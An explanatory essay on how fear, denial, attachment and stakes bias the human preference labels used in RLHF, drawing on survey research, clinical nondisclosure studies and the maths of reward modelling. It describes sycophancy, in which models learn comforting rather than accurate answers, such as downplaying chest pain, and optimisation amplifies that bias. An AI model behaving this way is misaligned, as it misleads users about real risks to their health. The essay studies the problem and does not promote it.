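# How fear, denial, attachment and personal stakes distort the human feedback used to train AI

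## How human reports become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as tact or usefulness. People report which of two answers is better, a second model learns to predict those reports, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method treats each report as evidence about the answer. But the person reporting may be frightened, unwilling to face something, fond of the assistant they are rating, or worried about the consequences of an honest reply. Any of these can bias reports consistently in one direction. Doctors, survey researchers and psychologists who study witnesses have dealt with the same problem for decades, sometimes with an independent record of the truth to check the reports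 against.

Suppose a user writes that their chest has hurt all week when they climb stairs and asks whether it is serious. The comforting answer is that it is most likely a strained muscle and should pass with rest. The blunt answer is that chest pain during exertion can be a sign of heart disease and that the user should see a doctor today. The user is frightened and badly wants the comforting answer to be true.

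### Collecting the comparisons

Before people judge a model's answers, developers have usually trained it on sample conversations, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) counts this step as the first stage of RLHF. The model then writes several answers to one prompt, and a person evaluates them. Anthropic's *model training notice* lists the criteria as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The result is usually a preference label, which records that one answer beat another. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert says the main reason for asking people to compare answers is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

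Converting a rater's judgment into a training label discards much of the information in it. Anthropic's early interface let raters mark a preference on an eight-point scale with no tie, but the training used only which answer they preferred. If two raters compared the same answers about chest pain, and one found the blunt answer slightly better while the other found it vital, they produced the same label. The label is also relative, so one answer is marked as better even if both are wrong.

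Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. A paid rater judging an answer about someone else's chest symptoms has no illness to fear, though the work may weigh on them in other ways, and knows only what is in the transcript. The user has far more at stake and also knows what they left out, such as a father's death from a heart attack at fifty. Users mostly report through a thumbs up or down on a single answer, although some chat products also show them two answers side by side. Some companies train on these ratings, and some use them only to evaluate models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, includes chats that users flagged with the thumbs buttons among the data that may go into training.

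Lambert treats it as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, and credits the question to the researcher John Schulman. Separating the two roles should reduce sycophancy, because a stranger has no personal beliefs in the conversation for the model to flatter. But this is awkward in long conversations, where a second person would have to choose each reply before the exchange could continue. The stranger also has no way of knowing about personal circumstances that the writer hasn't mentioned.

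### Fitting the reward model

The next step turns labels into scores. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually tie that number to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the chance that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of one point gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a difference of two gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 raters chose the comforting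 answer, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 in that answer's favour.

Few real pairs get a hundred labels. The reward model learns from many different pairs at once and picks up whatever the winning answers have in common. If comforting answers win across many health questions, the model starts to score comforting answers higher, even on questions that nobody rated. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture accompanying the textbook, lists what goes into this single score: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used. The score doesn't separate the qualities of the answer from the influences on the annotator.

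### Optimising against the score

Developers then train the chatbot to raise its score, with a charge for straying too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the standard objective, which in the notation used here is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

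Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same chance for the starting model. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty: the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (zero when they match), times a strength $\lambda$. The ideal solution has a simple form:

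$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting model gives only two answers, one comforting and one blunt, with equal probability, and the comforting one scores higher by the 0.85 from above. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained model gives the comforting answer 70% of the time, which matches the raters' own split. Weakening the penalty amplifies the raters' majority preference, raising the model's rate to 84% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 97% with $\lambda = 0.25$.

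The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want. In experiments that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, the reward model's scores kept rising after scores from a larger "gold" reward model had begun to fall.

Best-of-N uses the reward model without retraining anything. The chatbot draws N answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. If the chatbot is as likely to be blunt as comforting, and every comforting answer outscores every blunt one, the user sees a blunt answer only when all N draws are blunt. With four draws, that happens one time in sixteen. Raising N has much the same effect as lowering $\lambda$. Neither procedure is the source of the lean towards comfort. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a bias in the learned reward but does not create it.

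### What human labels still do in 2026

Much of the training of current models no longer depends on anyone's opinion. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or a test, and the result helps set the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model marks the answer on each criterion, and the marks are combined into a single score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both methods, alongside human feedback, as sources of reward.

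AI developers still use human comparisons. In the system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes engaging crowd workers for "preference selection", and its October 2026 model summaries (Anthropic, 2026) list user feedback among the data that may go into training. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

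Human raters are hard to replace for questions like the chest-pain one. The condition of the user's heart is a matter of fact, but no program can look it up while the model trains. An AI judge could grade the two answers, and might do it well, but its labels could still be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models took on human cognitive biases during pretraining and fine-tuning.

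### The assumption of fixed reliability

Everyone who works with preference labels knows that people make mistakes. The common way to allow for this is to put one extra number, $\beta$, into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y')\,]\big)$$

Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, and $\beta$ represents how reliably a person picks the better answer. (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for $1/\lambda$, a different quantity.) At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, they come closer to choosing the higher-scoring answer every time. Plain Bradley-Terry is the case $\beta = 1$.

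*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula by starting from a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The model of that person that adds no further assumptions (the one with maximum entropy) is this formula, with $\beta$ falling as the margin widens. The labels alone cannot determine $\beta$, because doubling every score and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward, meaning some known scores to compare the choices with.

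Developers typically fix $\beta$ at one value for all raters and all questions, which, as Horter and colleagues point out, treats every error as uniform noise. Any positive $\beta$ makes the better answer more likely to be chosen. So if 70% of people pick the comforting answer, that answer gets the higher score, and changing $\beta$ only changes the size of the gap. No positive $\beta$ can account for the possibility that most people picked the worse answer because they were afraid.

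*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a noisy model with a learned rationality level $\beta$ can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward, and that overestimating $\beta$ is especially harmful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this kind of noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to choose well. The two positions are probably compatible. Trusting a doubtful source less is useful when a better source is available, and the 2022 experiments drew on several types of feedback. If nearly all the labels are biased in the same direction, there is no better source to rely on.

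### Random noise and distortion

Suppose that calm people would choose the comforting answer 48% of the time, so that the blunt one narrowly wins. Now let a fifth of the labels come from people whose fear makes them 15 percentage points likelier to choose comfort. The average moves by $0.2 \times 0.15$, or three points, to 51%, and the winner changes. (The fifth and the 15 points are figures that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for illustration. Nobody has measured them in real preference data.)

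Chance also affects the result. With 100 independent labels, the typical chance error in that percentage is about five points, enough to hide the three-point distortion. With a million labels, it is a twentieth of a point. The extra data removes nearly all the random error but none of the distortion, so the wrong winner now seems certain.

Plain carelessness does less damage. If every rater hits the wrong button one time in ten, a true split of 60 to 40 shows up as 58 to 42. The gap shrinks, much as it would with a lower $\beta$, but the better answer still leads.

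The usual quality check looks for raters who disagree with their colleagues, so it will not find a distortion that the raters share. Shared conditions also make random error average out more slowly as raters are added. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between the labels within each group. Together, these raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the three-point shift harder to estimate but does not change its size.

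### From an event to a label

A report can go wrong before anyone clicks a button. In a standard account from survey research, *Background Papers*, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues divide answering a question into understanding it, retrieving the facts from memory, making a judgement and selecting a response. In one of their examples, a respondent is asked whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. They may take that to mean this calendar week and the one before. They may merge two similar visits in memory, or think an upsetting visit was more recent than it was. Even if they get all of this right, they may leave the visit out to avoid embarrassment.

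That account begins with something already in memory. But a person must perceive an event, such as chest pain, before remembering it, so turning the event into a label involves perceiving, remembering, judging and reporting.

Memory error acts mainly at the second step, as when the user forgets that the pain began before the weekend's heavy lifting. Denial acts mainly at the third, where the user remembers the pain but cannot accept that it might be their heart. It can also affect what they notice or let themselves recall. Withholding happens at the last step, when a user who suspects heart trouble leaves out the worst symptom, perhaps because a diagnosis would mean losing a driving job. Attachment can act at either of the last two steps. Someone fond of the assistant may sincerely overrate its answer, or may see the fault and not want to mark it down.

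Researchers divide the steps differently. *Best practice versus actual practice*, an audit of surveys in medical education, includes the decision whether to tell the truth in the judgement step, while *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* treats editing answers as a separate, final step. Tourangeau (2018) acknowledges in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* that the step model neglects motives and social pressures. The model is much more useful for locating an error than for explaining it.

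It is well documented that people edit their answers to sensitive questions. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of survey research on subjects such as drug use and abortion, found that misreporting is common and depends largely on whether people have anything embarrassing to report and on how the survey is designed. Misreporting is also hard to detect because, as Böckenholt observes, the data show which questions people refused to answer but not which answers they edited.

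In the chest-pain case, people go through these steps twice, once when the user describes the symptom and again when someone labels the answers. If the user leaves out the pain running down their arm, the comforting answer looks sound even to a careful paid rater, who then labels it in good faith as the better one.

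## What people know but withhold out of fear

The user with chest pain chooses to leave out the pain in their arm because they drive for a living and have thought about what might follow if they mention it. In the simplest account, this choice depends on what a person expects to gain by speaking and what they expect to lose.

### Weighing the help against the cost

Let $H$ be how much the help would be worth to the person and $C$ how much the consequences would hurt, each compared with saying nothing. Let $p_H$ and $p_C$ be the chances the person gives to each. They report when

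$$p_H H > p_C C$$

The driver might value early treatment at 100 points but see only a 10% chance that the arm pain is serious, so the expected benefit of mentioning it is 10. If they count losing the licence as a loss of 40 points and see a 50% chance of it, the expected loss is 20 and they keep quiet. Then someone tells them that only a confirmed diagnosis puts the licence at risk, and they lower that chance to 20%. The expected loss drops to 8, so they mention the pain, even though their heart is in the same condition as before.

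The formula uses the person's own estimates, so a groundless fear can silence them as well as a justified one. Medically impaired drivers have some reason for fear, since six US states require doctors to report them, according to *Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians*. *Maximizing Quality of Life in Children with Epilepsy*, a review of childhood epilepsy, says patients in such states are known to start hiding seizures from their doctors.

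In *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews*, Neequaye, Luke and Kollback (2024) apply this reasoning to each piece of information separately, because a person may be frank about one fact and silent about another. In their main experiment, 369 people played an informant deciding which of 48 facts about a criminal gang to tell an investigator. Each fact had a 15% or 50% chance of helping the investigation and a 15% or 50% chance of endangering the informant. Players earned points for good outcomes and lost them for bad ones, and the five best scorers won up to about $106.

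The chance of a benefit strongly affected what players disclosed. Among the less dangerous facts, they disclosed 15.3% of those with a low chance of helping and 49.5% of those with a high chance. Among the more dangerous facts, the figures were 12.1% and 38.2%. Danger made less difference, and its average effect was not statistically significant, though people varied widely in how much it deterred them. *Exploring how members of illicit networks navigate investigative interviews* (Neequaye, Granhag and Luke, 2023) describes an earlier role-play in which 131 people in 22 groups acted as members of criminal networks, and each group planned for police interviews. They tended to disclose facts that seemed likely to bring benefits rather than harm, but how much either influenced them depended in large part on their group.

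The 2024 results therefore support the left side of the formula better than the right. One possible reason is that people aren't very afraid of losing points in a game. The formula may also overstate how much people calculate. *Theoretical conceptualization of online privacy-related decision making* questions whether people always weigh risks rationally before revealing things online, since distant harms are abstract and easy to overlook.

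### What patients keep from their doctors

The most direct evidence from outside the laboratory comes from asking patients. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed two online samples of US adults, one of 2,011 people with an average age of 36 and the other of 2,499 people aged 50 or over. It asked whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as that they had a poor diet or were not taking a medicine as prescribed. In the younger sample, 81.1% said they had, as did 61.4% of the older sample.

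The most common omission was disagreement with the clinician's recommendation, which 45.7% of the younger sample and 31.4% of the older sample had withheld. The second most common was not having understood the instructions (31.8% and 24.3%). These omissions are closely relevant to AI feedback because they concern people's reactions to advice. A clinician who sees a patient nod may wrongly conclude that the patient understood the advice and agreed with it.

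In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) used the same surveys to study respondents who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Of those affected, 47.5% in the younger sample and 40.0% in the older had withheld at least one of these from a clinician. Abuse had the highest rate of nondisclosure in both samples, at about 42% of those who had experienced it.

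Respondents could tick several reasons for each omission. The table gives the share of omissions for which they chose each reason, with the younger sample first.

| Reason for withholding | Everyday medical information | Depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or assault |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanting a lecture or judgement | 81.8% / 64.1% | 66.4% / 53.4% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% / 49.9% | 72.7% / 70.9% |
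| Not wanting to face a difficult change or follow-up | 32.7% / 35.2% | 62.4% / 51.1% |
| Not wanting it in the medical record | 34.5% / 30.6% | 57.1% / 52.7% |

People withheld everyday information mainly because the conversation itself would be unpleasant. Another common reason was not wanting to hear how harmful the behaviour was (75.7% and 61.1%). For graver matters, many more people also cited consequences beyond the appointment, such as treatment or a permanent record. The cost-benefit account would predict this, although the lists of reasons were not identical across items.

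Some omissions had reasons other than fear. For everyday information, respondents said they hadn't wanted to take up the clinician's time in 45.2% and 35.9% of cases, and that they hadn't thought it mattered in 38.6% and 32.9%. Some also wanted to protect the relationship. *A qualitative study examining the benefits and challenges of incorporating patient-reported outcome* (Monroe, Jabour and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews at an HIV clinic in which one patient said they would feel bad telling their doctor about drinking and missed medication. Patients there disagreed about whether telling a computer would be easier than telling a person.

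The two surveys counted anyone who had ever withheld information, so someone who hid one missed pill ten years ago counts the same as someone who lies at every appointment. The 81.1% is therefore not the share of appointments at which patients hide something. Counting this way also makes it harder to interpret the finding that people in worse health were more likely to have withheld something. Sicker people may be more secretive, but they probably also see more clinicians and have more chances to leave things out.

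The answers also don't show how much people hid, and a yes-or-no question about withholding can miss a partial admission. *I just held it to myself* (Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or in the year after birth. Some had admitted the thoughts but played down how serious they were. Many feared that a clinician would judge them unfit mothers or put them in hospital against their will. One told her clinician she was doing great because she was afraid of losing her child.

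People may have come up with the reasons they give afterwards. Those who hide things from a doctor may also hide them from a survey, in which case the true rates are higher than the reported ones. Respondents can only report withholding what they knew, so someone in denial about their drinking would not report hiding it. A survey of past withholding cannot establish how far reports fall short of the truth without a second report or a record to compare them with.

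### When the answer can cost a job

European rules make anxiety and depressive disorders grounds for suspending the medical certificate an airline pilot needs to fly. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,220 pilots anonymously through their union. Of these, 28.3% said they had not reported psychological symptoms to their medical examiner for fear of losing the certificate, and 54.0% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career.

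Pilots with more anxiety were more likely to withhold information. Based on the paper's counts, 27% of pilots without significant anxiety symptoms who answered the question did so, compared with 50% of those with a suspected anxiety disorder and 68% of those above the questionnaire's cut-off for a confirmed one. Part of this rise is unsurprising, since a pilot without symptoms has nothing to hide. To tell whether anxious pilots disclose less of what they experience or just have more to disclose, researchers need two accounts from the same person.

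*Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021) compared how ninety Australian officers answered the same questions about distress and post-traumatic stress on two surveys. Their employer ran the first, and the officers knew that a police psychologist might follow up on high scores. Within six weeks they answered again for university researchers, who linked the two sets of answers but promised not to show the employer any officer's results. Paid raters are in a somewhat similar position to the officers, because their employers may also see what they write.

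On average, officers disclosed to their employer 76.3% of the symptoms they reported confidentially. Across three groups of increasing symptom severity, the disclosure rate fell from 84.1% to 73.8% to 70.3%. Constables and senior constables disclosed 64.9% of their symptoms, while inspectors and superintendents disclosed 81.6%, perhaps because higher-ranking officers had more secure jobs.

Other explanations are possible. The confidential survey always came second, and the first one may have made officers more aware of their symptoms. If the researchers grouped officers by their confidential scores, chance could also produce part of the severity pattern. Some officers would land in the top group because they happened to score unusually high that day, and they would tend to score lower on any other survey, confidential or not. The estimates are also rough because each group had only about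 30 officers.

The British study *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) avoids the problem of order. It gave 611 military personnel in Iraq one of two versions of a questionnaire, alternating between an anonymous version and one that asked for a name, service number and home address. Scores indicating probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) appeared on 4.8% of the anonymous forms and 1.7% of the identifiable ones. Common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, also appeared more often on the anonymous forms (22.9% against 18.1%), but that difference could have been due to chance.

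The two studies agree most clearly on post-traumatic stress, which people reported less when they could be identified. In both, people also reported less general distress or depression when identifiable, but the difference was not statistically significant. The police did report significantly less anxiety to their employer. Fear and colleagues suggest that soldiers may see a traumatic stress disorder as a greater sign of weakness than ordinary strain.

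The British figures on severity are consistent with the police result but are much weaker evidence. Scores in the band well below the PTSD threshold were about equally common on both forms (8.0% anonymous, 7.5% identifiable), and the gap appeared only in the two highest bands. But the top band held just 15 people on one form and 5 on the other. The forms also went to different people, so we can't tell how much any one soldier held back. The stakes were lower too, because the researchers had promised everyone that commanders would not see their answers, yet a space for a name still made a difference.

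*Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening* found that soldiers were less likely to report suicidal thoughts when their answers were less private. On an anonymous questionnaire, 5.1% reported such thoughts, compared with 3.0% on a questionnaire linked to their health assessment and 0.9% in the official assessment itself. Of those who reported such thoughts anonymously, 56.4% had told nobody.

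Marshall and colleagues and Fear and colleagues both think it unlikely that people exaggerate on anonymous forms rather than hide things on named ones, since exaggerating anonymously gains them nothing. A record made beforehand offers a firmer check. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, compared US service members' pre-deployment questionnaires with their medical files and found the questionnaires a poor guide to who had a recent mental health diagnosis. Some people with a diagnosis may have misread a question or thought the problem was over. The files also cover only people who had already reached a clinician, so they contain nothing about soldiers who had told no one.

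### When the worst cases hide the most

Withholding does more harm when people with more severe symptoms hold back a larger fraction of them than when everyone holds back the same fraction. If the fraction is the same for everyone, the cases stay in the right order, and an analyst who knew the fraction could easily correct the scores by scaling them up.

On an invented symptom scale, a mild case truly scores 10 and a severe case 20. In one group, everybody reports 75% of their symptoms. In another, people with mild cases report 95% and people with severe cases report 65%. Each report also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows the typical reported scores and how often a severe case would score below a mild one.

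| | Mild case | Severe case | Average | Gap | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reporting | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 1% |
| Everyone reports 75% | 7.5 | 15 | 11.25 | 7.5 | 4% |
| Mild 95%, severe 65% | 9.5 | 13 | 11.25 | 3.5 | 20% |

The last column is $\Phi\big(-\text{gap}/(3\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both reports in a pair contain noise.

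Of the two groups that withhold, the one whose severe cases hide more has a gap between mild and severe scores less than half as wide as the other's, and in one pair in five the mild case scores higher than the severe one. An analyst looking only at averages would think the groups equally honest, because their averages are the same. A clinic that followed up everyone above 11.25, halfway between the typical scores, would miss 11% of severe cases if everyone reported 75%. With uneven reporting, it would miss 28% of severe cases and needlessly call in 28% of mild ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more severe cases only by calling in more mild ones. Marshall and colleagues warn that adjusting cut-offs cannot fix the under-reporting they found.

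With enough repeated reports, the order would still be correct here, because the severe case's reported score of 13 is higher than the milder case's 9.5. The order would reverse if severe cases reported less than 47.5% of their symptoms. The police figures are far less extreme. If officers with true scores of 10 and 30 disclosed 84.1% and 70.3% of their symptoms, they would report about 8 and 21. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 13, but the order would stay the same.

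The same thing could happen in the conversations that AI developers use for training. A user with alarming symptoms might leave out the worst ones, so that their message looks much like one from a user who has only a passing twinge and describes nearly everything. Neither a rater nor the reward model could then distinguish the two.

How often this happens is unknown, because the people in these studies were answering clinicians, employers, researchers or an actor playing an investigator. A chatbot can't suspend a licence, so users may tell it more than they would tell a doctor, but they may worry about who else will read the conversation.

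### Exaggeration for gain

Fear makes people understate their problems, but the prospect of a reward can lead them to exaggerate. Insurers and employers often commission an independent medical evaluation, in which a doctor who does not treat the patient judges how disabled they are. Patients who report worse symptoms can receive compensation, services or time off work.

In *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025) pooled 44 studies covering 9,794 people. They estimated that 35% exaggerated their symptoms, with individual studies ranging from 17% to 67%. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because the studies used unvalidated criteria to identify exaggeration.

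Clarke, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain due to assessed exaggeration*, reject the conclusion for chronic pain. They point out that one research group produced all 11 of the pain studies, mostly from one psychology practice's archives, using criteria it had devised itself. Two of the papers report using the same series of 772 referrals, so the review may have counted some patients more than once. Clarke and colleagues also distinguish exaggeration from malingering, which means deliberate deception for gain. A patient whom doctors have repeatedly disbelieved may emphasise their pain to be taken seriously, and may also be truly disabled.

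The objection about double counting applies to the pain studies, but most of the review's cohorts had brain injuries. A separate problem is that everyone in the review had something to gain, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the 35% is due to money. Most of the studies also used criteria that count a person as exaggerating only if they have such an incentive. Intent is even harder to establish. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* states that no test can confidently identify symptoms that a person produces on purpose.

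Some people may hide symptoms while others exaggerate them on the same questionnaire. Some of the British military medical and welfare officers interviewed for *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders* expected personnel to mask their symptoms, or to give misleading answers that would flag healthy people as ill. Raising every score to correct for withholding would inflate the exaggerated scores further.

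## Denial and motivated judgement

The driver who hides the pain in their arm knows it may mean heart trouble. Another user with the same pain may have decided they just slept on the arm badly. This person has nothing to hide, so they should give the same answer on a named form as on an anonymous one. Researchers who compare the two kinds of form to detect withholding would therefore miss them.

Clinicians call it illness denial when a patient does not accept a diagnosis or plays down what it means. Such patients often put off seeing a doctor or neglect their treatment. Denial and withholding are hard to tell apart in practice, because people can half suspect something and avoid thinking about it. Privacy might help them disclose a little more, but only what they have already admitted to themselves.

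### Measuring denial

It is hard to ask people about something they don't acknowledge. *Psychological Assessment of Illness Denial in Medical Settings* (Carrozzino and Gostoli, 2026) reviewed 72 studies and found twelve instruments for assessing illness denial. Seven are questionnaires for patients, and five rely on a clinician's ratings.

One of the questionnaires asks heart patients whether, deep down, they doubt that they had a heart attack. Another asks people with diabetes whether they often deny to themselves what the disease can do to their body. Anyone who says yes to the second question is at least partly aware of the denial, so questionnaires like these are probably better at finding people who push a thought away than people who never have the thought.

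An interviewer can notice things that the patient does not. On the Hackett–Cassem scale, an early interview for heart patients, pairs of raters agreed closely (reliability coefficients were 0.84 and 0.89 in two groups of ten patients). But raters can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing, and critics objected that parts of the scale had little to do with denial. Using another interview, the Diagnostic Criteria for Psychosomatic Research, one study found denial in 68% of primary care patients and another found it in 3.5%. Differences between the patients probably don't explain the whole gap.

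The Denial Questionnaire compares a patient's account of how they were before a heart attack with the account of someone close to them, usually a partner. A more negative account from the partner counts as a sign of denial. Patients tended to remember themselves as less anxious, exhausted, resentful and dependent than their partners remembered them. In a follow-up study, patients who had waited more than half an hour to seek help denied their exhaustion and resentment more than those who had sought it sooner. However, partners' accounts are not objective, and a worried partner may exaggerate.

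Carrozzino and Gostoli rate the evidence for most of the instruments as strong, largely because scores differ between groups of patients or change over time. This is weaker support than the rating suggests, because some of these results could have other explanations. For example, the reviewers count it in the scales' favour that patients who score high on denial often report less anxiety and depression, but patients who were simply calm would produce the same result. The reviewers also warn that most of the studies include little information about the relationship between patient and clinician. This matters because a patient to whom nobody has properly explained the illness can appear to be in denial.

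Denial can also help. In some of the studies, heart patients with more denial stabilised faster in hospital or spent fewer days in intensive care. Denial is more dangerous when the patient still has to decide whether to get help. One study found that people with asthma scored higher on denial after a life-threatening attack, when they had the most reason to take their symptoms seriously.

### Delay after a heart attack

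Heart attacks are a good test of whether denial changes what people do, because hospitals record when patients arrive and each hour of delay matters. Several small studies found a link between denial and delay. *Causal beliefs, cardiac denial and pre-hospital delays* (2008) reports that, among 177 patients, those with higher denial scores were more likely to take over 130 minutes to reach hospital.

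The largest of these studies is less clear. Fang, Albarqouni and colleagues (2016), in *Is denial a maladaptive coping mechanism which prolongs pre-hospital delay in patients*, questioned 533 patients in Munich soon after they left intensive care. All had had a severe type of heart attack that shows up on an electrocardiogram. The researchers split the patients near the middle of the range of denial scores, so the 224 they called deniers are just the higher-scoring part of the sample.

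| | Higher denial | Lower denial |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay, all patients | 216 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Median delay, patients who took 3 to 24 hours | 356 minutes | 316.5 minutes |
| Reported severe pain | 46.6% | 55.6% |
| Recognised the symptoms as a heart attack | 40.5% | 51.3% |
| Waited for the symptoms to pass | 63.4% | 61.7% |

The overall difference of 16 minutes could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The 40-minute difference is less likely to be chance (p = 0.02), but the researchers noticed it when they inspected the graph of delays, and they selected patients for the comparison by how long they delayed, which is what the comparison is meant to explain. The 40-minute difference is therefore more a reason for another study than a finding. Carrozzino and Gostoli nevertheless cite Fang and colleagues among the evidence that denial predicts delay.

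Fang and colleagues suggest that severe symptoms overcame denial in the patients who arrived within three hours. The deniers had about as many complications and stays in intensive care as the other patients, so their lower pain doesn't seem to reflect milder heart attacks.

Asking survivors afterwards creates several problems. The study left out patients who needed resuscitation and could not include anyone who died before reaching hospital. If denial kept some people at home until they died, a sample of survivors would make denial look safer than it is. Patients also had to recall when their attack began. Someone who took the first hour of pain for indigestion might date the attack from when the pain became unbearable, which would make their delay look an hour shorter and hide the effect of denial. Finally, patients answered the denial questions after learning what had happened to them.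 One item is about not having been afraid on hearing the diagnosis, and a person might agree with it truthfully, without being in denial.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems. Giordano, Mercuri and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral delays in seeking care among post-acute myocardial infarction women*, interviewed 22 Italian women within five days of emergency treatment, reasoning that emotion colours very early accounts and that people forget or reinterpret events later. Tang, Hu and Han (2026), in *Symptom Denial and Cultural Constraints*, checked the times that 16 patients in China gave them against ambulance and hospital records, though both studies could interview only survivors.

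These interviews also show how hard it is to tell denial from an honest mistake. Twelve of the 16 Chinese patients had not connected their symptoms with their hearts. One took stomach pills and waited in the car for them to work. Another had been reassured by a normal ECG at an earlier check-up. A 44-year-old said they had never imagined having heart trouble at their age, which Tang and colleagues describe as denial. But heart attacks are uncommon at 44, and a normal ECG is real evidence. These patients may have reasoned sensibly from what they knew and still been wrong.

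*Surviving to Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Sancassiani, Montisci and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies of delay among heart attack patients and found them too varied to combine into one estimate. Most concerned how patients interpreted their symptoms. In one, the risk of a long delay was about 6.9 times as high among patients who did not think the problem was their heart. Another study, of 592 patients, found that men who had feared they were dying were about twice as likely to reach hospital within two hours. Fear made the driver hide a symptom, but it seems to have made these men act, perhaps because going to hospital could prevent what they feared.

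### How a wish affects a judgement

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want something to be true try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and may combine them into new beliefs. They usually accept the conclusion only if they find enough support. They don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts, so they feel objective.

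The user with chest pain might accurately remember lifting boxes at the weekend and having a clean check-up last year, but not think of their father, who died of a heart attack at fifty. Kunda stresses that motivated reasoning has limits, because people who cannot find a reasonable case for what they want to believe often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

Wanting a particular answer can also affect how long people keep looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and watched for it to turn green. Some had been told that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was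 ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom the unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again. Decision Science News also reports another of the experiments, in which people who liked a student went through many cards of unflattering information looking for something good, while people who disliked the student soon stopped.

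Checking a result twice seems careful, but checking only the bad results creates a bias. Suppose a test is wrong one time in ten, for sick and healthy people alike. Someone accepts good news at once but repeats the test after bad news, and believes the second result. If they are sick, the chance that they end up with a false all-clear is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

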